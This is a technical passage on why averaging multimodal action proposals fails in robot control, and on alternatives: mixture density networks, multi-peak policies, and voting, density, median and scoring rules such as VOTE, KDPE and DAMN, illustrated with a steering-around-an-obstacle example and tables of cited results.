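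Jordan and Rumelhart proposed measuring the error at the hand instead of at the joints. The learner first builds an internal model that predicts the hand's position from the joint angles, then uses it to turn errors in position into corrections to the angles. Two different correct sets of angles then have zero error, while a bad average of them has a large error. For the car, the equivalent would be to train on whether the predicted path clears the obstacle instead of how closely the steering matches a demonstrator's.

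Ghahramani kept the joint angles as the target but changed what the learner estimates. He fitted a mixture of 60 normal curves to 1,000 pairs of hand positions and joint angles for an arm with three joints, then tried three ways of turning the fitted mixture into an action. The errors below are root-mean-square distances between the intended and actual hand positions, for an arm that is 2.5 units long:

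| Source of the joint angles | Error |
|---|---|
| Network trained on squared error | 1.211 |
| Mean of the mixture | 1.128 |
| Random draw from the mixture | 0.247 |
| Mean of the most probable component | 0.134 |

The last three rows use the same fitted mixture, so they isolate the harm of averaging better than a comparison between two separately trained networks could. The mixture contained the information needed to reach the targets, and taking its mean discarded most of it.

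He found a similar gap in a model of the vocal tract, where different tongue positions can produce the same vowel. The mean reproduced the vowel's resonant frequencies with an error of 169.9 Hz, and the most probable component with an error of 15.6 Hz.

### Mixture density networks

Bishop combined a mixture of this kind with a neural network. A *mixture density network* takes in the situation s and outputs the parameters of m normal curves:

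p(a | s) = α₁(s) · N(a; μ₁(s), σ₁(s)²) + … + α_m(s) · N(a; μ_m(s), σ_m(s)²).

The weights αᵢ are positive and add up to 1, and each curve has its own centre μᵢ and width σᵢ. For an action with c numbers, the network outputs (c + 2) · m values in all. Training minimises −log p(a | s) over the demonstrated actions.

On average, this loss equals the forward divergence plus a constant, and the forward direction is the one that put the single curve on top of the obstacle. With two curves, the network can put one at −0.5 and the other at +0.5, and the forward divergence falls to zero. The direction of the divergence therefore matters mainly when the policy has too few peaks for the data. Bishop recommends at least as many curves as there are distinct answers, and his early experiments with more showed no significant loss of performance.

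The robot still has to execute one action, and the designer can read it off in several ways:

- **The mean**, α₁μ₁ + … + α_mμ_m, is the squared-error answer again, and in the steering example it hits the obstacle.
- **The tallest curve** is the one with the largest αᵢ/σᵢᶜ. If the curves barely overlap, its centre is close to the most likely action.
- **The most probable curve** is the one with the largest αᵢ, whatever its width.
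- **A random draw** from the mixture works as in the previous section.

Bishop tested the mixture density network on an arm with two links of length 0.8 and 0.2, which can reach some points with the elbow either up or down. A network trained on squared error missed its targets by 0.0578 (root mean square), and a mixture density network with two curves missed by 0.0053. The squared-error network missed by the most where both elbow positions work. The two elbow angles average to a straight arm there, so the hand overshot to the edge of the arm's reach.

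### A pushing task with a fork

These arms were simulated, and the overlap between solutions was built into the geometry. Wang, Dasari and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulate by Seeing*, set up a comparable fork for a real robot arm. The robot had to push an object to a target without disturbing an obstacle in the middle. Of the 100 demonstrations, half went left and half went right. Each method then had 20 trials:

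| Method | Pushing without the obstacle | Pushing round the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning by regression | 70% | 0% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 65% | 90% |
| Distance-based method | 85% | 95% |

Behaviour cloning learned to push the object straight into the obstacle and failed all 20 trials. Two other methods avoided this. Implicit Q-learning learns action values from recorded data, while the distance-based method of Wang and colleagues takes candidate actions from the demonstrations and executes the one predicted to end closest to the goal. Both clearly outperformed behaviour cloning, with one succeeding in 18 of 20 trials (90%) and the other in 19 (95%), though a difference of one trial is too small to rank them.

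The first column comes from a task with different demonstrations, so the drop from 70% to 0% is only a rough measure of how much the fork hurts performance. Still, the 70% makes general incompetence an unlikely explanation for the 0%. Pan, Zhou and their colleagues doubt that averaging explains why squared error does poorly on ordinary benchmarks. The result is compatible with their doubts, because Wang and colleagues designed this task so that one situation had two equally common answers.

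### Actors with several peaks

Reinforcement learning has no demonstrations to average, but a policy with one peak can still fail to reach the best action. Such a policy usually has a normal curve for each number in the action. *PFPN* (Xu and Karamouzas, 2021) describes how training shifts the curve's mean towards a sampled action that does better than expected and away from one that does worse. If actions with low rewards lie between the current mean and the best action, the mean can settle at a worse local peak in reward. If the rewards are symmetric around the mean, as they are for a car heading straight at an obstacle, successes on the left and right shift the mean in opposite directions.

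Their policy replaces each normal curve with 35 narrower ones spread along the range of that number. The network outputs only the curves' weights, and training moves the curves to where good actions are. On simulated humanoid and dog characters, this policy imitated recorded movements better, learned faster or both. But it draws each number in the action separately, so at the junction in the earlier example it could combine the speed of the wide bend with the curvature of the tight one.

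In *Categorical Policies*, Islam and Huber (2025) first draw a discrete code, then draw the whole action from a normal distribution that depends on the code. Because all the numbers in the action share one code, they can belong to the same plan. The code consists of several variables with a few values each. Eight variables with eight values each give 8⁸, or nearly 17 million, combinations. A policy whose code was a single variable with 64 values learned nothing useful in the two tasks where they tried it.

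On six simulated control tasks, with five training runs each, these policies matched or beat policies that use a single normal curve, and their results varied less between runs. Islam and Huber attribute this to better exploration. The experiment does not show whether the codes stand for strategies such as "pass on the left". The network that produces the action receives the code but not the state, so the codes must also specify every fine adjustment of the movement.

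The evidence for multimodal actors on standard tasks is mixed. *Comparing Deterministic and Soft Policy Gradients for Optimizing Gaussian Mixture Actors* (Dey and Sharon, 2024) reports that Baram and colleagues found no clear benefit from mixtures in 2021. They gave two reasons, that the benchmark tasks have only one mode and that a mixture with equal weights tends to collapse into a policy that acts like its mean.

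Dey and Sharon try to prevent that collapse. Each curve in their actor starts from its own point and moves toward actions the critic rates higher, while an extra term in the loss pushes the curves apart. Between two and five curves worked best. The method beat mixtures trained with the usual stochastic gradients on three of six simulated robots and did about as well on the other three. On robot-arm tasks with rare rewards, it did worse than those mixtures but better than a single deterministic actor.

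On an empty road with one best action, the push moves some of the curves away from that action, so the designer has to balance variety against accuracy.

### Weaknesses of a single peak

When two peaks are equally good, a mode-seeking policy learns one of them by chance. Ke and colleagues note that the result depends on where training starts and how common each mode is. Either side is safe for one car, so the choice hardly matters unless a designer later averages several such policies, which may have settled on different sides.

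The tallest peak may also contain little probability. Suppose 90% of demonstrations follow a curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the other 10% follow one with a standard deviation of 0.005. The narrow curve is more than twice as tall, so choosing the most likely action means choosing the action preferred in only 10% of demonstrations. The difference in height grows with the number of values in the action. With seven values, as for a typical robot arm, a curve half as wide in every dimension is 2⁷ = 128 times as tall for the same weight, so it is still the taller one with only 1% of the demonstrations. Bishop warns that sparse data can make a width artificially small, and that choosing the curve with the largest weight is less sensitive to this.

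Neither the average nor the peak depends on how good the actions are. If 60% of drivers pass on the left out of habit, which has a value of 0.6, and 40% pass on the right, which has a value of 1, a policy that follows the majority gets 0.6. A policy that copies a randomly chosen driver each time would get 0.76 on average.

A peak in the action value can also be too narrow to use. Suppose steering through a gap between two parked cars is worth 1, but only within 0.02 of the correct angle, and the steering motor has an error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The car then gets through only 31% of the time. A lower, broader peak worth 0.8 would be a better choice, but an actor that picks the action with the highest estimated value will not choose it unless the estimate includes the motor's error.

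A small change in the scene can also switch the chosen peak. Bishop plotted the most probable answer for each input in a simple problem with up to three answers per input. Each prediction was accurate, but the predictions jumped from one answer to another where the answers' weights crossed. Suppose the share of demonstrators who pass on the left rises from 45% to 55% as the car's starting position shifts by 10 cm. The policy changes sides in the middle of that strip, where a 1 cm error in the measured position can reverse its choice from one step to the next. The car then alternates between left and right, much as it would if the policy sampled a new action at every step, and it needs one of the previous section's methods for keeping to a plan.

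A policy that has learned only one strategy has no alternative if that strategy becomes unavailable. Islam and Huber give the example of an agent that makes coffee with liquid milk and finds that the milk has run out. A policy that kept both recipes can switch to powdered milk. A policy with a single peak can switch only if it learned a different peak for situations without liquid milk, which requires training data that include them. Whether to discard the rarer strategies therefore depends on how well the training data cover the cases in which the common one fails. Keeping several trained actors preserves those strategies, but the system must then choose among their proposed actions at run time, for example by voting.

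## Voting on the proposed actions

Three of the five steering actors propose going left and two propose going right, so a majority vote should send the car left. But no two actors propose the same number, so each proposal gets one vote. A voting rule for continuous actions therefore has to set how close two proposals must be to count as votes for the same action. If that distance is too small, each proposal still gets only one vote, and if it is too large, left and right count as the same action.

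### Counting proposals in bins

The simplest rule that Duell and Udluft describe is *binning*. The designer divides the range of each number in the action into equal bins. The system then picks the bin with the most proposals and executes either the mean of those proposals or the bin's centre.

With bins of width 0.2 starting at −1, the bin from −0.6 to −0.4 wins as expected, with three proposals against two in the bin from 0.4 to 0.6. The mean of its three proposals is −0.517, which has a value of 0.983, and its centre is −0.50, which has a value of 1.00.

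The result depends on where the bin edges fall. Bins of width 0.25 have an edge at −0.50, which separates actor 1 from actors 2 and 3, so the vote ties at two each. With bins of width 0.2, actor 1 sits exactly on an edge, and steering at −0.61 instead of −0.60 would move it into the next bin and cause the same tie.

The centre of a bin can also be a harmful compromise. With bins of width 0.5, actors 2 and 3 share the bin from −0.5 to 0. Steering at its centre, −0.25, hits the obstacle, while steering at the mean of the proposals in the bin, −0.475, is safe. Saphal and colleagues use the mean, with five bins for each number in the action. In the steering example, their bins would be 0.4 wide and the left would win by three votes to two.

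### Picking the most crowded proposal

A density rule has no fixed edges. It gives each proposal aᵢ a score,

dᵢ = Σⱼ exp(−|aᵢ − aⱼ|² / r²),

and executes the proposal with the highest one. Statisticians call this kernel density estimation, or the Parzen window method. Each proposal adds 1 to its own score. A neighbour adds 0.78 at half the distance r, 0.37 at distance r and only 0.02 at twice that distance.

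With r = 0.2, the scores of the five actors are:

| Actor | Proposed steering | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.60 | 2.35 |
| 2 | −0.50 | 2.72 |
| 3 | −0.45 | 2.51 |
| 4 | +0.50 | 1.94 |
| 5 | +0.55 | 1.94 |

The car steers at −0.50. The rule can only return a proposal that some actor made, so it never creates a midpoint.

Duell and Udluft scaled their actions to the range from −1 to 1 and used a much smaller distance, r = 0.001. Saphal and colleagues used 0.0001. At r = 0.001, even the closest proposals in the example, 0.05 apart, add only e⁻²⁵⁰⁰ to each other's scores, which a computer rounds to zero, so all five scores are 1. Many programs break such a tie by taking the first entry in the list, in which case the ensemble would always follow actor 1.

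The density rule still did about as well as the others in Duell and Udluft's tests, perhaps because many of their policies proposed nearly identical actions at the same limit, such as the full 15 newtons.

A slightly larger r can also give a misleading result, because the closest pair wins regardless of how many proposals lie nearby. Suppose r = 0.02 and actor 5 steers at 0.54 instead of 0.55. Actors 4 and 5 are then the closest pair, so the car goes right even though three of the five actors prefer left.

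### Removing outliers one at a time

Duell and Udluft's third rule needs no distance setting. It computes the mean of the proposed actions, removes the action furthest from that mean, and repeats until two are left. The system then executes the average of those two, or one of them chosen at random.

1. The mean of the five is −0.10, and the furthest proposal is +0.55.
2. The mean of the remaining four is −0.26, and the furthest is +0.50.
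3. The mean of the remaining three is −0.52, and the furthest is −0.60.
4. The proposals left are −0.50 and −0.45, with an average of −0.475.

That action has a value of 0.975. The procedure works because three left-hand proposals pull the mean towards them, which makes the right-hand ones look like outliers.

With only two actors, the rule removes neither action and averages both, which brings back the original problem. The problem can also occur with three actors. If they steer at −0.50, +0.05 and +0.50, the rule removes −0.50 and averages the other two to 0.275, which hits the obstacle.

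### The median

The median of the five proposals is −0.45, which is on the majority's side. The median is always on the majority's side when more than half of the actors agree on a side.

Without such a majority, the median can be as bad as the mean. If actor 3 drops out, the remaining proposals are −0.60, −0.50, +0.50 and +0.55. The median of an even number of values is usually the average of the middle two, which here is 0, the centre of the obstacle. Using either of the two middle values instead would avoid the crash.

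That does not help if a faulty actor's proposal falls in the middle. If actor 3 proposes steering at +0.05, two proposals are lower and two are higher, so its proposal is the median even though no other actor proposes a similar action.

| Rule | Original five | Without actor 3 | Actor 3 faulty at +0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.10 (crash) | −0.01 (crash) | 0 (crash) |
| Bins of width 0.2, mean of the bin | −0.517 | Tie | Tie |
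| Density, r = 0.2 | −0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Removing outliers | −0.475 | +0.525 | +0.525 |
| Median | −0.45 | 0 (crash) | +0.05 (crash) |

The ties are harmless if the system picks one of the tied bins. They cause a crash if it averages them.

When actions have several dimensions, the usual method takes the median of each dimension separately, so the result can combine parts of different proposals. Suppose one actor proposes moving a gripper 1 cm forward, another 1 cm to the left and a third 1 cm up. Along each axis, two of the three propose no movement, so the median action is to stay still, which none of them proposed.

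### When two clusters merge into one peak

The density score can also be calculated for every possible action, including those that no policy proposed. This gives a smooth curve, and a system could execute the action where the curve is highest. Each proposal adds a bump, called a kernel, to the curve. The kernel's width determines whether the executed action falls within one cluster or is a compromise between clusters.

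Two normal curves of equal height and standard deviation σ add up to a curve with a single peak exactly when their centres are at most 2σ apart. Améndola, Engström and Haase (2017), in *Maximum Number of Modes of Gaussian Mixtures*, trace such conditions to work by Cohen in 1953 and Eisenberger in 1964. A normal curve bends downwards within σ of its centre and upwards beyond that. When the centres are less than 2σ apart, the midpoint is within σ of both, so both curves bend downwards there and their sum has a peak. If the centres are further apart than 2σ, both curves bend upwards at the midpoint, and the sum has a valley there.

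For an even split between −0.5 and +0.5, the two peaks merge into a single peak at 0 when σ reaches 0.5. In the density formula σ = r/√2, so this happens at r ≈ 0.71.

If the clusters are unequal, they can merge at a greater separation. Améndola and colleagues give a condition that guarantees a single peak when the curves have weights α and 1 − α:

separation ≤ 2σ · √(1 + |log α − log(1 − α)| / 2).

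For a split of three to two, the right-hand side is 2.19σ. The merged peak starts on the majority's side and moves towards the mean as the kernel widens. For the five actors, the results are:

| Kernel width σ | Number of peaks | Highest peak | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 2 | −0.51 | Passes on the left |
| 0.4 | 2 | −0.49 | Passes on the left |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.40 | Passes on the left |
| 0.6 | 1 | −0.28 | Crash |
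| 1.0 | 1 | −0.13 | Crash |

A single peak is therefore not always harmful, but between widths of 0.5 and 0.6 it moves into the pit.

A rule that scores only the actual proposals is safer. Even with r = 2, it picks −0.45 from the original five. But a wide kernel favours proposals near the middle, so if the faulty actor proposes +0.05, the rule picks that proposal when r = 2.

*The topography of multivariate normal mixtures* extends the threshold to actions with several numbers. A mixture of two normal curves with the same spread can have two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. This distance combines the differences in all the numbers. Two plans that differ by one standard deviation in each of seven numbers are √7, or about 2.6, standard deviations apart, so they can form separate peaks even though the difference in any one number is too small to produce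 two peaks by itself.

With more than one dimension, new peaks can also appear in the middle. Améndola and colleagues describe three equal round bumps at the corners of an equilateral triangle. For a narrow range of widths, there is a fourth peak at the centre. In their example, it is about 0.6% lower than the other three. A search of the whole space would reject it, but a search that climbs from the average would stop there.

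When the action is a single number, widening a normal kernel never adds a peak to the density estimate, so a designer can widen the kernel gradually and watch the clusters merge. *On the number of modes of Gaussian kernel density estimators* (2024) notes that no other kernel guarantees this. According to *A review of mean-shift algorithms for clustering* (2015), even the normal kernel does not guarantee it in two or more dimensions.

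### Choosing a cluster and averaging inside it

A hybrid rule chooses a cluster by vote and then averages the proposals in it. For the five actors, it gives −0.517. The vote prevents a compromise between left and right, and averaging still cancels some of the noise among actors that agree.

Roboticists were already using this idea in 1992, when Yen and Pfluger described a simulated mobile robot that had to follow a path and avoid obstacles in *A Fuzzy Logic Based Robot Navigation System*. Their controller graded every direction from 0 to 1 on desirability and on prohibition, meaning how strongly the distance sensors ruled it out. Each direction's combined grade was the smaller of its desirability and one minus its prohibition.

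The controller still had to turn this curve into one direction. The standard method was to take the curve's centroid, which is the average direction weighted by grade. If an obstacle divided the good directions into two regions, the centroid could fall between them. Yen and Pfluger instead split the curve into regions and took the centroid of the region with the largest area.

Suppose the car prefers to steer slightly left, with desirability 1 − |u + 0.1|, and rules out every |u| below 0.3. The allowed region on the left has an area of 0.315 and the one on the right 0.18. Their combined centroid is −0.17, which hits the obstacle. The centroid of the larger region is −0.56, which is worth 0.94.

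Yen and Pfluger introduced the method with R. Langari in *A defuzzification strategy for a fuzzy logic controller employing prohibitive information* (1992), which reports that the method avoids abrupt changes in the command. This is true while one region stays clearly larger, but when the two are nearly equal in area, a small change in a sensor reading can still switch the robot from one side to the other.

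*Mean shift* is a common way to find clusters among separate proposals. It starts at one proposal, moves to the average of all proposals weighted by their closeness to the current point, and repeats until it stops moving. Proposals that lead to the same peak form one cluster. With r = 0.2, a search from actor 3's proposal moves from −0.45 to −0.503 and settles at −0.514.

### VOTE

The overlapping predictions of a robot policy can form clusters too, because predictions made at different times may follow different plans. Lin, Taherin and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Model Optimization for Real-Time Robotic Manipulation*, use a hybrid rule to combine them in a system called VOTE. At each step, the rule:

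1. collects the newest prediction for the current action and up to seven earlier ones;
2. measures the cosine similarity of each to the newest, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for the opposite one;
3. puts predictions with a similarity above 0.5 in one group and the rest in another;
4. executes the mean of the larger group, or of the dissimilar group if there is a tie.

The newest prediction always belongs to the similar group, but it loses if most earlier predictions disagree with it. Lin and colleagues compared this with other ways of using the same model's predictions. The success rates, in per cent, were:

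| Rule | Google Robot, visual matching | Google Robot, visual aggregation | WidowX robot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ensemble | 60.9 | 56.3 | 24.0 | 47.1 |
| Temporal ensembling | 70.5 | 60.3 | 30.2 | 53.7 |
| Adaptive weighting | 71.9 | 60.3 | 49.0 | 60.4 |
| Plain average | 72.1 | 59.6 | 53.2 | 61.6 |
| VOTE | 74.9 | 60.2 | 58.3 | 64.5 |

The plain average gained 14.5 points over using no ensemble, and voting added only another 2.9. Voting helped most on the WidowX robot, where Lin and colleagues ran 24 trials on each of four tasks. If they tested the plain average on the same number of trials, voting's 5.1-point lead there is a difference of only five runs, which chance could easily produce.

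The rule's dissimilar group can contain more than one plan, because it includes every prediction unlike the newest one, even when those predictions are unlike one another. Suppose the newest prediction moves the arm up, three earlier ones move it left and four move it right. The seven earlier predictions win the vote, and their average is a slight movement to the right that matches none of them.

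The similar group can also contain conflicting actions. Lin and colleagues define an action as seven numbers, the last of which is the gripper value, 0 or 1. Suppose one prediction moves the arm 0.5 to the left and another moves it 0.5 to the right, both with a gripper value of 1. Their cosine similarity is (1 − 0.25)/(1 + 0.25) = 0.6, so the rule treats them as similar and averages their movements to zero. With a gripper value of 0, their similarity is −1 and the rule separates them. Comparing the movements without the gripper value would avoid this problem.

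### Median Temporal Ensembling

Jiang replaces the weighted mean in temporal ensembling with a median, taken separately for each number in the action, mainly to protect the robot from corrupted predictions. One bad prediction can shift a mean by any amount, but the median stays within the range of the good predictions as long as fewer than half are bad.

To test this, Jiang attacked simulated robot policies by making small, harmful changes to the camera images behind some of their predictions. Each attack affected several queries in a row out of every seven. Other tests replaced images with blank frames, as a faulty camera might. The success rates, in per cent, include these:

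| Task and condition | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Move a can, no corruption | 100 | 100 |
| Move a can, attack on 3 of every 7 queries | 33.5 | 67.5 |
| Move a can, blank images in 2 of every 7 queries | 51.0 | 69.0 |
| Fit a square nut, no corruption | 98 | 98 |
| Fit a square nut, attack on 4 of every 7 queries | 41.0 | 60.0 |

Across 25 combinations of task, settings and corruption level, the median never did worse than the mean, and it did significantly better in 15.

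On clean data, the two rules had the same success rate in five of eight configurations. In the other three, the median's effect ranged from a loss of 4 percentage points to a gain of 7, and none of the differences was significant. This fits the earlier evidence that these benchmarks contain few lasting forks. If the overlapping predictions had often split between left and right, the two rules would often have produced different actions, and their success rates would probably have differed more.

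The median would only partly help with such splits. In the earlier example of eight overlapping chunks that each go left with probability 0.6, the mean steers into the pit 88.5% of the time. The median does so only when the chunks split four to four, which happens 23% of the time. With seven chunks, an even split is impossible, so the median never steers into the pit.

Ties also weaken the median's protection against corrupt predictions. When fewer than half of the overlapping predictions were corrupt, the median stayed within the range of the good ones at all 53,704 steps that Jiang checked, while the mean fell outside that range at 81% to 93% of those steps. When exactly half were corrupt, the median fell outside the range 71% to 84% of the time.

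Because the median treats each number separately, it almost never returned an actual prediction (only 0.03% of steps in one test). The result was usually close to a prediction, with a gap of about 13% of the average distance between predictions.

Jiang also tested the *medoid*, the prediction with the smallest total distance to the others. Because it is always one of the original predictions, it never combines numbers from different ones. With two of every seven queries under attack, the medoid succeeded in 94% of 50 runs, compared with 88% for the median and 60% for the mean. Larger tests found no significant difference between the medoid and the median. In the steering example without actor 3, the medoid of the remaining four actions is −0.50 or +0.50, which avoids the median's crash. But when the faulty actor proposes +0.05, that action is the medoid because it has the smallest total distance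 to the others.

### Density selection for robot trajectories

*KDPE* (Rosasco, Ceola and colleagues, 2025) applies density selection to samples from a diffusion policy. The policy generates 100 action sequences for the same observation, each from different random noise. KDPE scores the eighth action of each sequence, the last one the robot will carry out before it plans again, and executes the sequence whose eighth action has the highest density.

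The distance between two actions has to combine different kinds of quantity. KDPE measures the straight-line distance between gripper positions, the smallest rotation angle between orientations, and the difference in gripper opening. It divides each by its own kernel width, then adds the squares of the results.

Rosasco and colleagues tested the method on ten combinations of simulated task and training data, with 100 runs each. They repeated the baseline, which picks a sequence at random, three times. They also tried the least crowded sequence, and a version that scores whole sequences. The success rates, in per cent, for policies with a convolutional network were:

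| Selection | Average | Tool Hang |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.9 | 62 |
| Highest density | 88.2 | 76 |
| Lowest density | 71.6 | 7 |
| Highest density of the whole sequence | 84.2 | 68 |

The lowest-density row shows how much unusual samples can hurt performance, especially in a task that needs precision. Avoiding them is enough to explain the improvement, even if there are no rival plans to choose between. With a transformer network, the average rose only from 79.3% to 81.2%.

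On a real robot arm, KDPE did slightly better than random selection in all four tests, with 144 successes in 210 attempts against 136, but that difference is well within chance. Generating 100 sequences instead of one increased the time from 77 to 90 milliseconds, and scoring them added 3 milliseconds. Rosasco and colleagues considered ordinary clustering methods but judged them too slow for a robot that must react continuously.

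### Sparse votes in many dimensions

Voting becomes harder as actions contain more numbers, because proposals have more ways to differ. Suppose two actors that agree on a plan have a 0.8 probability of falling into the same bin for any one number. If an action has seven independent numbers, the two actors match on all seven only 21% of the time. With five bins per number, there are 78,125 possible combinations of bins, far more than the number of actors.

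Density scores also shrink as the number of dimensions grows. With r = 0.2, a proposal that differs by 0.1 in a single number adds 0.78 to its neighbour's score. It adds 0.17 if it differs by 0.1 in all seven numbers of an action, and less than one millionth if it differs by that much in every number of an eight-action sequence. Rosasco and colleagues attribute the poor result of their whole-sequence version to this problem and note that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

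A wider kernel restores the votes but also makes different plans more likely to merge. KDPE scores one action from each sequence, which is a practical compromise. If two sequences pass an obstacle on opposite sides but end at the same place, KDPE would count them as votes for the same plan. It would not blend their paths, though, because it executes one complete sequence.

### Flips between decisions

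If the votes come from fresh random samples, the winner can change from one decision to the next. Suppose each sample goes left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4:

| Samples per vote | Right wins | Two successive votes disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 48% |
| 5 | 32% | 43% |
| 100 | 2% | 4% |

Voting over a few sampled actions barely improves on drawing one. Voting over many samples gives much steadier results, but only if one option is clearly more likely than the other. If the two are equally likely, successive votes disagree about half the time, however many samples the system takes.

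Separately trained actors with fixed preferences give steadier votes. A close result, such as three to two, can still flip if one actor switches its vote as the car moves. The system then needs one of the earlier methods for keeping to a plan.

*SegDiff* (2026) combines such a method with averaging. A sample from new random noise may approach an object from a different direction than the stored plan, so *SegDiff* starts the new sample from noise that it recovers from the stored plan, which keeps both on the same approach. If the stored plan is still valid, the robot averages the two. If the scene has changed, the robot deletes the stored plan and follows only the new prediction.

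### Majorities that share an error

A vote helps only if the majority is right; otherwise, adding votes makes the wrong choice more likely. Suppose a parked truck blocks the left-hand route in the table above, and 60% of the samples ignore it. A single sample chooses the safe side 40% of the time, a vote of five does so 32% of the time, and a vote of 100 only 2%.

Language models show the same pattern when a system samples several answers and returns the most common one. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that this lowers accuracy on most of the hard science problems tested with small models. If a model's most likely answer is wrong, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to return it. In the study's tests, neither the level of agreement nor the model's uncertainty about each word predicted which problems would benefit from voting.

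A rule that rewards agreement could also favour doing nothing. Ruan and colleagues found that successful runs usually matched the model's predictions of the future better than failed runs did, but in some tasks, such as turning on a tap, failed runs matched better. The robot often stalled in failed runs, and a motionless scene is easy to predict. Selecting more carefully at the start of a run reduced the number of these failures.

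No voting rule in this section can remove an error that shifts every proposal equally. If all five actors steer 0.3 too far to the right, the mean, the median and the most crowded proposal also move by 0.3. Jiang tested a similar case by placing a disruptive image patch in the robot's surroundings, where it affected every prediction in nearly the same way. Success fell to 19% with either the mean or the median.

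Voting can also reject a correct action because it is rare. Rosasco and colleagues point out that a robot in an unfamiliar state may need a rare action sequence to recover, and KDPE would discard it. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026) compared voting with a verifier, a model that judges each candidate action, on simulated household tasks. The candidates usually included at least one correct action. Voting improved as the number of samples grew, but the verifier improved more with the same amount of computing.

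## Scoring candidate actions instead of blending them

Voting counts how many actors prefer an action but does not measure how good the action is. Under a scoring rule, the actors or separate judges score every candidate action, and the system executes the one with the highest total. If the scores are accurate, a bad compromise between two good actions scores lower than either of them, so the system can avoid it.

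In the running example, a scorer that penalizes collisions gives the averaged steering of −0.10 a score of −10 because it causes a crash, and gives every proposal at least 0.90. Even a very inaccurate scorer can reject the average, because ranking it above the worst proposal would take an error of more than 10.9. Picking the best of the five proposals takes more precision, since the top two score 1.00 and the next two 0.95.

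Scoring can also keep the benefit of averaging if the designer adds the mean to the list of candidates. On the empty road, the mean has a value of 0.99 and the best proposal has a value of 0.80, so the system executes the mean. On the blocked road, it executes one of the proposals. No rule that uses only the five proposals can do both.

Kaminka's lecture slides, *Command and Behavior Fusion*, give a case where the best action lies between the proposals. One module steers a robot away from an obstacle and allows headings from 20° to 160°, with 90° the best. Another steers towards a goal and allows −30° to 30°, with 0° the best. If each module reports only its best heading, the average is 45°, which is outside the goal module's range. Both modules allow any heading from 20° to 30°, but the system can find one only if each module also reports on headings other than its best.

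### DAMN

Roboticists built scoring into real vehicles in the 1990s. Rosenblatt (1997), in *DAMN*, describes the Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation, which picks an action "without the need to average commands". It ran on Carnegie Mellon University's Navlab vehicles, among others. Separate modules, called behaviours, handle tasks such as following a road or avoiding obstacles. To choose a turn, the system:

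1. collects a vote between −1 and +1 from each behaviour on every possible steering arc;
2. multiplies each behaviour's votes by its weight and adds them up, with weights that sum to 1;
3. smooths the totals with a Gaussian mask, which blends each arc's total with those of its neighbours;
4. finds the arc with the highest smoothed total;
5. fits a parabola to that total and the ones on either side, and steers at the parabola's peak.

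The last step lets the vehicle steer between the listed arcs, so it doesn't have to jump from one to the next.

Suppose the car in the running example has arcs 0.1 apart. The obstacle behaviour votes +1 for every clear arc and −1 for every blocked one. The goal is slightly to the left, and the goal behaviour votes 1 − 1.5·|u + 0.1|. The obstacle behaviour has a weight of 0.75 and the goal behaviour 0.25. With smoothing weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, some of the totals are:

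| Steering | Obstacle vote | Goal vote | Weighted sum | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +1 | 0.40 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| −0.4 | +1 | 0.55 | 0.888 | 0.888 |
| −0.3 | +1 | 0.70 | 0.925 | 0.550 |
| −0.1 | −1 | 1.00 | −0.500 | −0.519 |
| +0.4 | +1 | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.813 |

Before smoothing, the best arc is −0.3, at the edge of the pit. Smoothing lowers its total because the next arc is blocked, so −0.4 becomes the best. The parabola through the totals at −0.5, −0.4 and −0.3 peaks at −0.44, which has a value of 0.94.

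The exact weights matter little here. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the car steers at −0.45. DAMN's developers ran an obstacle behaviour and a goal behaviour with both pairs of weights, and each time the vehicle reached its goals without collisions. But a behaviour cannot vote below −1, however bad the crash would be, so if the obstacle behaviour's weight falls below about 0.17 in this example, the goal behaviour outvotes it and the car hits the obstacle.

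A behaviour called Maintain Turn reduces oscillation by voting against turns in the opposite direction to the current one. Suppose the car is already turning right, and Maintain Turn votes −1 on every left-hand arc with a weight of 0.1. With the other weights scaled down to compensate, the best total falls to 0.70 for left-hand arcs and 0.73 for right-hand arcs, so the car keeps going right. If a truck then blocks the right-hand side, the obstacle behaviour's votes easily outweigh Maintain Turn's and the car goes left. The car can therefore hold its direction without committing to it for a fixed number of steps.

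DAMN chooses speed separately, but many of its speed behaviours take the chosen turn as an input. Each speed behaviour votes for the highest speed that satisfies its own constraint, such as not tipping over, and the system uses the lowest of these. At the junction in the earlier example, a car that had chosen the tight bend would be limited to 5 metres per second, so it could not take that bend at the speed meant for the wide one.

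Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation* describes a second version, in which the behaviours score places and other states of the world instead of steering commands. The system keeps these scores on a local map and works out where each possible action would lead. That lets it account for the vehicle's dynamics, such as a delay before it turns.

### Adding vectors

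Motor schemas, a rival design from the same period, add commands together. *Motor Schema-Based Mobile Robot Navigation* (Arkin, 1989) describes a system in which each schema outputs one velocity vector for the robot's current position. The vectors point towards goals and away from obstacles, and the robot follows their sum. This takes very little computation because no schema has to evaluate any movement other than its own.

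If an obstacle lies directly between the robot and its goal, the obstacle's push and the goal's pull act in opposite directions. Neither has a sideways part, so their sum doesn't steer the robot left or right. The robot slows down and stops where the two balance. In Arkin's solution for a blocked sidewalk, the schema that keeps the robot on the sidewalk weakens its pull once the robot has stopped, so that the robot can go around. In a hallway, where leaving the path would mean hitting a wall, the robot stays put and requests a new route from its planner.

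Engineers still blend commands. For example, *Robust Global–Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors* (Elgouhary and El-Wakeel, 2026) combines a controller that follows a planned path with one that steers towards gaps in the laser scan. A trained network outputs a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mix. As with the unequal weights discussed earlier, such a network can avoid a bad mixture only by outputting a number close to 0 or 1.

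### When adding scores gives the average again

A sum of scores can be highest at the average action. Suppose each of the five steering actors scores every action u as −(u − aᵢ)², where aᵢ is the actor's own proposal. The total is highest at −0.10, the mean of the proposals, because the mean minimises squared error. These scores contain no information beyond the proposals themselves.

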